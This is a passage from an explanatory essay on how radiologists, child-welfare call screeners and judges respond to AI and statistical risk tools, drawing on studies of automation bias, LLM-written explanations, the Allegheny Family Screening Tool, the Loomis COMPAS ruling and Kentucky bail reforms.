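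The study also does not show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses, because the researchers had no long-term records of the patients' health. In one breast case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign after new images. Trusting the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but the spot may still turn out to be cancer.

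In two of the three departments, good published results did not lead doctors to accept unexplained outputs. An AI research leader at Urbanside believed that doctors would accept them if a tool performed well, and some philosophers have argued that they should.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Experimenters can use cases with a known diagnosis to see whether a doctor was right to follow the tool. In a 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave readers some wrong AI suggestions. Trainees were right in about 80% of cases when the AI was correct and 20% when it was wrong, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. The gap of 60 percentage points overstates the harm from wrong suggestions a little, because correct suggestions had presumably helped with some of the 80%. When the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a finding that the reader had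 got right, experts were as likely to be misled as trainees.

The review describes another older, randomised study in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points. Adding AI-generated explanations did not reduce this loss.

Lee and colleagues had 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of which contained malignant nodules. A more accurate AI improved their performance more than a less accurate one did, and also made them more inclined to accept its suggestions. This is reasonable, since a source that is usually right deserves more trust. But it means radiologists are likely to question an excellent tool's rare errors less than a poor tool's frequent ones. The Urbanside breast radiologists expected most marks to be false, so they were unlikely to follow one blindly.

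On average, however, readers can benefit from a good tool even if they sometimes accept its mistakes. In a recent study of prostate MRI, 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 examinations with and without AI. With AI, their sensitivity (the share of significant cancers they flagged) rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, and their specificity (the share of men without such cancers whom they cleared) rose from 46.7% to 50.1%. These improvements are modest, and the readers still flagged about half of the men who had no significant cancer. But both measures improved, whereas lowering the threshold for flagging a cancer would have raised sensitivity and reduced specificity.

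We can learn little from averages like these about how an individual doctor uses a tool. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a small trial of software that proposes text for reports. Two of the three radiologists accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the other accepted 41%. As with the tax inspectors, we cannot tell from these rates who was right.

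### Machine-written reasons

The Urbanside tools could not explain their outputs. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write a fluent justification for any diagnosis they produce, which might seem to solve this problem.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, answering in their own words. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

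The step-by-step argument worked best. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The bare diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The list also did the most harm when the model was wrong. In those cases radiologists gave the model's wrong first suggestion as their diagnosis 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. *Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's press release on the study, suggests that a list can seem to cover every possibility, so doctors look no further.

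Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only partly. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step argument shared its mistake 30% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis without the argument did so at about the same rate, 25% or 31% depending on what explanation, if any, came with it. The argument therefore seems to have given them no extra protection against the model's errors. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it had to reason step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three forms, the format no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference, and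 a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured the step-by-step group. The format is promising, but the experiment does not establish how it works.

A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026, examined who benefits from a model's help. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports the main results in *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from one of two models. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each image and was right 76% of the time. The older GPT-4o read the images itself and was right 27% of the time. Each reader had first assessed the cases alone, according to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, an account of the study by the software supplier RT Medical.

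The researchers rated the quality of the models' reasons. Better reasons lowered the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79), but raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a woman had a mass in her chest wall, and the model gave the wrong type of tumour with a persuasive argument that scored four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers accepted it. In another case, three of five readers started with the wrong diagnosis. All three changed their minds after reading the model's excellent argument for a fungal infection, which was correct, so all five had the right answer.

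Expertise was the best protection the researchers found against accepting a wrong suggestion. More expert readers had much lower odds of doing so (odds ratio 0.54), and readers who were more confident in their own view had somewhat lower odds (0.80). Machine-written reasons therefore seem safer when experts read them. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used cases from a teaching collection.

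In a study from the Technical University of Munich published in May, less experienced readers gained the most from such help at reading brain MRI, while expert neuroradiologists improved only marginally, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. The two findings are compatible, because someone who relies heavily on advice gains or loses a lot depending on its quality, and is also the least able to judge that quality. A trainee who would get half of the Seoul cases right alone, and who always adopts the model's answer, would get 76% right with the better model and 27% with the worse one.

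Inexperienced readers may also receive worse advice. The Munich researchers found that the model was more accurate when a more experienced reader described the images to it. The better model in the Seoul study also worked from a radiologist's description. So some of the models' apparent expertise in these studies came from doctors who had already seen what mattered in the images.

Readers in Seoul also did better when the model was confident. Knowable Magazine quotes Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of an imaging technology company, who wants every tool to report a confidence estimate instead of a plain yes or no. That would help if the estimates were calibrated, but they often are not. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A correct answer earned points in proportion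 to the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer lost them, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but they scored lower because several gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. A doctor relying on stated confidence would find those errors the hardest to catch.

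### The incentive to follow

One of the Urbanside lung radiologists said she knew of nobody who looked less closely at a case because of the AI, because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible." For her, signing the report was a reason to check. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* recommends that radiologists keep the final say, partly so that hospitals can manage their legal liability.

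Legal responsibility can also make it risky for a radiologist to overrule a tool. An American patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below professional standards and caused harm. A radiologist who misses a cancer can argue that it was hard to see, but that argument is weaker if a tool had circled the cancer and she dismissed the circle, because the patient's lawyer can show it to the jury. Jurors are unlikely to give as much weight to the many false circles she was right to dismiss.

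The threshold rule from the tax example shows how this could change her decisions. Let *a* be the harm of testing a healthy patient and *b* the harm of missing a cancer. She should order the test when the probability of cancer exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose that missing a cancer the tool had marked carries an additional cost to her, *c*, in the form of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Her threshold for marked patients becomes

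*a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

If *c* is 20 on the same scale, the threshold for a marked patient is 1/40, or 2.5%. She will send a marked patient with a 3% risk for immediate tests, but would tell an unmarked patient with the same risk to come back in six months. The mark may be a good reason to raise her estimate of the risk, but the 3% already accounts for it. The extra tests protect the doctor but expose the patient to a needle or radiation.

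Patients seem to add pressure in the same direction. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine being screened for lung cancer. Some read that a radiologist put their risk at 1% to 2% and advised another scan in six months, while an AI put it at 5% to 15% and advised immediate tests. Their average agreement with this radiologist was 4.01 on a six-point scale, against 4.57 for participants whose radiologist gave the same advice without any AI. 48% would have followed the advice, compared with 63%. They were also less willing to recommend the radiologist to friends. When the radiologist was more worried than the AI, her ratings did not fall.

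These participants were imagining themselves as patients, and jurors who have heard expert witnesses might think differently. The experiment also had no group in which two human doctors disagreed. Perhaps people side with whoever is more worried, and would have judged a radiologist who overruled a cautious colleague just as harshly.

In either case, the doctor is safest adopting the more alarming of the two readings. But a doctor who always did this would wrongly flag more healthy patients. If the doctor and the tool each wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients, and their errors were unrelated, the doctor would end up flagging 19%.

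The Urbanside breast radiologists faced the same legal risk as their lung colleagues but routinely dismissed marks. There were so many marks that a doctor who acted on each one would have recalled a large share of her patients, which no department could handle. Fear of a lawsuit probably influences decisions more where marks are rare and the tool has a good reputation, which is also where the tool is most often right.

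Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors might examine outputs more carefully if regulators made them explain in writing why they overruled one. The rule could backfire if agreeing still took only a click, because a doctor with three minutes for each patient would have another reason to agree. Asking for reasons in both cases would avoid this, but it would take time that the breast department could hardly have spared.

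Hospitals can also have someone other than the signer settle disagreements with the AI. The 2026 review describes a breast-screening programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram before anyone consulted the AI. If both saw nothing but the AI flagged the case, an arbitrator decided whether to recall the woman. Across tens of thousands of examinations, this extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. The arbitrator knew the AI had flagged each case, so she may have felt some of the same pressure, but she saw only the disputed cases and could give each one her attention.

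Another proposal would save work by having a second radiologist read a mammogram only if the AI disagrees with the first. A simulation on more than 280,000 examinations found that this could maintain the quality of screening with up to 87% fewer second readings. Only one doctor would then read most women's mammograms, and if that doctor and the AI both missed a cancer, the doctor alone would be accountable.

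More than a quarter of the doctors who answered a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training in AI, and only 11% had received a lot, Knowable Magazine reports. Kottler would like radiologists to know, for instance, if a particular tool is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. She would also track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, and talk to anyone who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

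## Social workers: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

A call screener in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, must decide whether the county should send an investigator to a family's home. She has the county's records about the family, a risk score from 1 to 20, and a report from a teacher, doctor or neighbour. She never sees the child, whereas a radiologist can look again at the spot that a tool has circled.

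State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These make up about 82% of reports, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county's summary of an outside evaluation. County staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make these decisions. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool for the county.

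### What the score predicts

The tool estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. The county would presumably rather predict abuse and neglect, but it has records of removals and no full record of which children are abused or neglected.

At first the tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and the screener saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* why they dropped this second prediction from the next version, in late 2018. A child may be reported many times simply because the parents are fighting over custody. Black children are also more overrepresented among reported children than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to flag them. And many of the calls that scored high on this model had not seemed to screeners to need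 investigation.

The data come from child-welfare, jail and juvenile probation records, and from mental health and addiction services. The second version of the tool added birth records. Its developers started with 451 variables describing the child, the family and the alleged abuser. They used logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that the Dutch police used to forecast burglaries, with a penalty that set the less useful weights to zero and left 126 variables in the model.

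The program then ranks the estimated probabilities and divides them into 20 equal groups. A child who scores 20 is in the riskiest 5%, but the screener cannot tell from the score whether the chance of removal is 20% or 60%. If a report names several children, she sees only the highest score. This helps explain why 24% of reports qualified as high-risk in 2019 even though the top three scores cover 15% of the children's records.

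When one reported child was later removed from home and another was not, the second version gave the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for Black children and 77% for others.

### What the screener sees

For most calls, the screener sees the score on a coloured bar running from green to red, with no reasons given. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, she sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. A supervisor can override this, but the 2019 rules require a written justification. A low-risk protocol preselects closing the report without an investigation. In 2019 it applied to scores below 11 when every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 the county had extended it, without needing a new model, to scores up to 12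 when every child was at least seven, so more reports were preselected for closing.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This is a sensible precaution, because an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might be quicker to recommend removing a child. The prediction would then help cause the removal it predicted.

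An experiment in Northampton County suggests that the worry is realistic. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements among the children at highest predicted risk. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, so the extra placements may well have protected children. But a model that predicts placement will look more accurate than it was if its scores increase placements.

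### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year or so, some scores were wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one displayed. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch, and excluded cases in which the screener had no choice.

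The screeners clearly took notice of the tool. Among reports whose correct score called for what was then named a "mandatory screen-in", the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. But the screeners did not simply do what the score suggested:

| Score on the screen | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| 11 to 15, and should have been higher | almost 60% |
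| 11 to 15, and correct or too high | about 30% |
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory", but only because of the fault | 57% |

When the score was too low, the screeners often sent an investigator anyway. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in the same score band. This is better evidence for the screeners' judgment than agreement with the corrected score, which is only a prediction. It isn't fully independent, since the investigators could read the same family history as the screeners.

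The screeners were worse at catching false alarms. They and their supervisors still investigated 57% of the families the tool had wrongly placed in the mandatory group. Many of those errors may have been small, but the researchers also found no clear sign that screeners recognised overestimates below the top scores. This may be because screeners have far more to fear from missing an abused child than from sending an investigator unnecessarily.

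In the prescribing experiment described earlier, people missed errors when the software gave no warning. The Allegheny screeners did much better. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was because the screeners could still open the original records, where the family history was correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The second advantage will not last, because anyone who joined the office after August 2016 has never done the job without a score.

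The screeners corrected many individual scores but apparently didn't discover the fault behind them. A single override looks like a difference of opinion, but someone who had collected the overrides and looked for a pattern might have found the zeros much sooner.

### Arguing with a number

Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the screeners for a study published in 2022. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they found that screeners used the details of an allegation to build a causal story about the family, then relied on the score or overruled it. The screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different data to see what changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it.

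Running the tool again is a reasonable way to test a hidden formula, but the screeners should hardly have needed to do it. The model is so simple that the county could show them what had raised a score, as with the Dutch burglary forecasts. A list of inputs might have exposed the faulty zeros, but De-Arteaga and colleagues see a risk that screeners would have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

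Some screeners told Kawakami's team that they felt pressure to follow the tool or didn't want to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county replies that supervisors always have discretion and regularly use it, and this is supported by the fact that a third of the supposedly mandatory cases went uninvestigated. But only an override needs a written explanation, the same imbalance that seemed risky for radiologists.

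Other workers have readily disagreed with the scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and to particular risk factors, or lacked context. They seldom changed their decisions to match the score, though they did not object to such tools on principle.

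These criticisms are largely true of such models, but they apply to every score, including the correct ones, so a worker cannot use them to decide which scores to reject. "It only knows their history" is a good reason to overrule a score if the worker can add what has changed since. Otherwise it is an excuse, because it could be said of any family.

### Would an investigation help?

The tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, but the screener has to decide whether somebody should visit this week. A high risk of removal does not always mean that a visit would do much good.

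Let *r*₀ be the chance that a child comes to serious harm if nobody investigates, and *r*₁ the chance if somebody does. The benefit of investigating is the difference:

*r*₀ − *r*₁

Suppose one family has a long record with the county. An investigator visited last month, found the mother in treatment and arranged for the grandmother to move in. Another visit might reduce the chance of harm from 30% to 28%. A second family has hardly any record, but a teacher reports that the mother's new partner has begun threatening the child. A visit to this family might reduce the chance of harm from 15% to 5%. The first family would probably get the higher score, yet visiting 100 families like the second would spare ten children from harm, compared with two for 100 families like the first.

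The screener knows about the partner because the teacher told her. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation. The second included it as a set of variables, but a variable for the type of allegation cannot convey everything a caller says, or how the caller came to know it.

The target also shares a weakness with the tax office's inspection records, because removals partly reflect officials' own habits. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may be predicting the system's response instead of the underlying danger. To check, they linked 82,211 records of reported children to hospital data. Compared with the rest, children rated high-risk had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury and 1.46 times the odds of one for an injury from abuse. The researchers found no clear overall link between a high-risk rating and cancer, which they used as a control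 because it should be unrelated to neglect.

This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the habits of officials. But for children who were not Black, the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, which is unlikely to be due to chance. So the score may also reflect something else, such as how often families use the hospital.

The county's case for the tool rests partly on how screeners performed without it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports on an older page about the tool that staff had been closing 27% of the highest-risk cases without investigation and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Both figures depend on a statistical estimate of risk, so some of the screeners' apparent mistakes may have been cases like those of the two families above.

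### The Colorado trial

A randomised experiment can show whether children fare better when workers have a score, whatever the score predicts. Grimon and Mills ran one in Larimer County, Colorado, described in *Better Together?* (2025), using a similar tool that Vaithianathan and her colleagues developed. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of families, and worked as before for the others. The sample numbered 4,681, and the teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it.

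Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. Grimon and Mills put the reduction at 29% in an earlier version of the paper, so its exact size is uncertain. The trial is part of a research programme led by people who build these tools, though the researchers registered it in advance and used hospital records the agency did not control.

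The teams improved by investigating more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, and their choices often differed from a selection based on the score alone. Notes from the meetings suggest that with the tool, teams paid more attention to family structure and recent changes. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more time for the current allegation. They also suggest that the teams were considering the benefit of a visit, while the tool predicted only risk.

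The researchers could not directly test whether the county would have done even better by always following the score, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the tool decide alone. Their estimates suggest that workers with the tool outperformed the tool alone, but these estimates depend on assumptions that the trial did not test.

The trial is the best evidence in this field for leaving the decision with a professional, but other professionals using other scores might not do as well. These workers discussed each case as a group, knew what kind of information the tool used, and had their own sources of information.

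### Race and the choice of comparison

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to the summary of their findings in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the tool's decisions were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions. But the county maintains that the tool has reduced racial disparities.

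Both can be right, because Cheng's team compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone, while the county compares them with screeners who had no tool. The county's strongest figures come from a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was launched. The researchers accounted for other changes by tracking the gap among reports that the tool did not affect.

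Other estimates are less impressive. The outside evaluation, by Stanford researchers, found that the overall gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the result was not statistically significant. The evaluation also compared the period before the launch with one that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw only slight changes in the first 17 months.

The Colorado trial suggests how people and a score might correct each other. Teams without the tool investigated Black children with low scores at unusually high rates, and teams with it investigated fewer of them. The workers also seem to have protected Hispanic and poor children from some of the investigations that a rule based on the score would have caused. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so the finding about Black children needs repeating elsewhere.

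### What parents can find out

Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital in 2021 because she was dehydrated. She recovered, but the county took her into custody. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke, and they wondered whether their disabilities had counted against them. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, describes the case in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* She says a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," when they asked what they could do to get their daughter back.

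According to the county, no caseworker should have known that. If Frank's account is accurate, either the score had been shared more widely than intended or the caseworker was guessing. How much the score mattered is also unclear, because other people made the later decisions. Two years after the case began, the Hackneys were still waiting for their daughter's return.

Parents have little chance of settling such questions. Anjana Samant of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the magazine that she knew of no agency that tells parents or their lawyers the score. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group also objected that the tool had no way to amend past data. Somebody else's jail record in a father's file could therefore raise his family's score for years without his knowing.

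Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who developed the tool with Vaithianathan, answers that the score is advisory and only one part of a wider review. The county has been unusually open about the tool. It has published the methods, commissioned evaluations, and let researchers study the tool's mistakes. This helps experts judge the model, but it doesn't help a parent dispute an individual score. A family court will examine the reasons for removing a child, but if the score really stays with the call screeners, the judge has no reason to ask about it.

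The complaint about disability concerns the behavioural health records. An ACLU analysis, described in an Associated Press report carried by Youth Today, found that a family's use of behavioural health services could add up to three points to its score. Three points would lift a family from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18. Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues in the ABA Journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids public bodies from using such screening criteria. Putnam-Hornstein replies that she knows of no child-welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that leaves out mental health and substance use.

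She has a point, since a parent's addiction can put a child in danger. But the second version of the tool recorded only whether somebody had received a service and how long ago. It had no information about whether the treatment was working, which a screener can ask about. A parent who paid for private therapy would presumably have left no record of it in the county's data.

Frank filed a complaint for the Hackneys with the US Justice Department, and says the department opened an investigation in February 2023. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to such tools, reports that the investigation had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also describes a new federal programme offering $6 million to child-welfare agencies to pilot predictive analytics, including tools for use when a call comes in.

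Allegheny County still uses its tool. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". The older page described it as the likelihood that the child would need to leave home, and as recently as 2024 the county said the model predicted court-ordered removal. If it still does, the older wording was better, because "removal" may remind a screener to ask whether this child is in danger, while "harm" may lead her to think the score already shows that.

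## Judges: risk scores in bail and sentencing

Unlike an Allegheny County call screener, a judge who sees a risk score must sit in public, hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court may overturn her decision. Wisconsin's highest court relied on these safeguards in the appeal of Eric Loomis, when it allowed judges to use a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain. Loomis's judge had told him that COMPAS, the commercial program described earlier, identified him as a high risk to the community.

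### The case of Eric Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Justice Bradley, 2016), prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account. The judge also received a report on Loomis's background with a COMPAS assessment attached. Its three bars showed a high risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime.

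The report also contained a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how harsh a sentence to impose. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

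Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He could not check its accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score judged him by statistics about groups and took his sex into account.

On secrecy, Loomis relied on earlier rulings that a defendant must be able to see and answer the information a court uses to sentence him. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same printout as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including one recording 12 previous arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer, or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

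The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Reports that include COMPAS scores must now warn judges about five things:

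- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

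The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

One part of the ruling is hard to apply. The court allows judges to use low scores to divert offenders from prison but forbids them to use scores to decide who goes there. If two defendants differ only in their scores and the judge diverts the one with the low score, the judge has used the scores to decide which of them goes to prison.

### What a judge can correct

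Bradley's argument assumes that a judge can make up for what she doesn't know about a score. She can deal with a wrong input. If Loomis had been arrested seven times instead of the 12 entered, the corrections department could have rerun the program with the right number, as some Allegheny screeners did with their tool.

She can do much less about a wrong weight or an unsuitable comparison group. Even the direction of an error may be unclear. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, which would have raised his score. The state said it compared men only with other men, in which case his sex may not have raised it. The court never settled which account was true but still concluded that the program's use of gender promoted accuracy.

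The judge in Loomis's case later explained that he had used the COMPAS score to corroborate his own findings. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history. A judge who considers a long record and then treats the score as corroboration counts much of that record twice.

The written warnings don't solve this problem because they are the same for every defendant. They may persuade a judge to give all scores less weight, but they can't help her tell a good score from a bad one. The report on Loomis already contained a warning, but the prosecutor still asked for a sentence based partly on the score.

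Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine. But she also acknowledged that her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it over her dissent, without giving a reason. A trial judge with a full calendar would probably struggle to understand the tool any better.

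Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction is easiest to apply when the score makes no difference. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. But if a score carries any weight, it will change the sentence in some close cases. Those are the only cases in which the score matters, and the ruling gives much less guidance on them.

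### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia tested risk assessment for sentencing in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The state hoped to reduce its prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the researchers detected no fall in imprisonment. They also found no gain in public safety. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

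The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, and Stevenson and Doleac think this suggests the judges had aims other than the tool's. Such aims can be legitimate. Bradley's opinion quotes Wisconsin's corrections department saying that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. A judge might accept that this man is likely to offend again but think that his youth makes him less to blame. She could reasonably give him a shorter sentence, though the decision would look like a mistake to anyone who counted only new crimes.

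Other departures are harder to defend. *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard Data Science Initiative, 2021) summarizes the Virginia research and reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

Pennsylvania's judges seem to have paid even less attention to their state's sentencing tool, introduced in 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that they overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations.

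### Bail in Kentucky

A score might be more useful at a bail hearing, where the judge has little time. These hearings usually last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). In that time the judge must estimate how likely the defendant is to flee or be arrested again. She can then keep him in jail, release him on conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring, or release him without restrictions.

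Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and made the assessment mandatory in 2011 to reduce its jail population. A 2018 brief by Stevenson and Doleac for the American Constitution Society found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The brief also found that judges varied widely in how readily they released low-risk defendants, so a defendant's chance of release depended partly on which judge heard the case.

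The Intercept (2020) reports an apparently larger effect, a rise of 13 percentage points in release without bail in the first months after the change. The two figures may well be compatible, because a defendant who would once have paid bail and is now released without paying counts toward the 13 points but not the four.

The economist Albright used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In June 2011 the state began recommending lenient bail in lower-risk cases. Judges already received information about each defendant's predicted risk, and the predictions stayed the same. Albright found that the lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%, which suggests that they did more than inform judges about risk.

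Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake does her less harm when she can point to an official recommendation. The radiologist's threshold for a marked scan, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), shows how this could work. For a judge, *a* is the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved, *b* is the harm of a crime by someone released, and *c* is the harm that crime does to her through bad publicity or lost votes.

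With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *c* = 6, a judge will jail a defendant if his risk exceeds 10%. If a recommendation to release reduces *c* to 1, the threshold rises to 20%. She would then release a defendant with a 15% risk, although nobody has learned anything new about him. A lenient recommendation relieves some of the pressure on a judge to detain, whereas an AI mark on a scan may pressure a radiologist to order more tests.

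In Kentucky, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Their overrides created a racial disparity, whereas workers' overrides in Allegheny County seem to have reduced the racial bias of the tool's decisions. The Kentucky judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out, but they would need to explain why those facts counted against Black defendants more often.

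Frequent overrides also occur outside Kentucky. *Judging Risk* describes a lawsuit over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, in which a federal judge found that local judges had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, argue that the way courts have introduced these tools has limited their benefits. Having judges follow the tools more often would help only if the tools are usually right when judges disagree with them.

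### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's criminal history and age. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. The PSA's method is public, unlike that of COMPAS.

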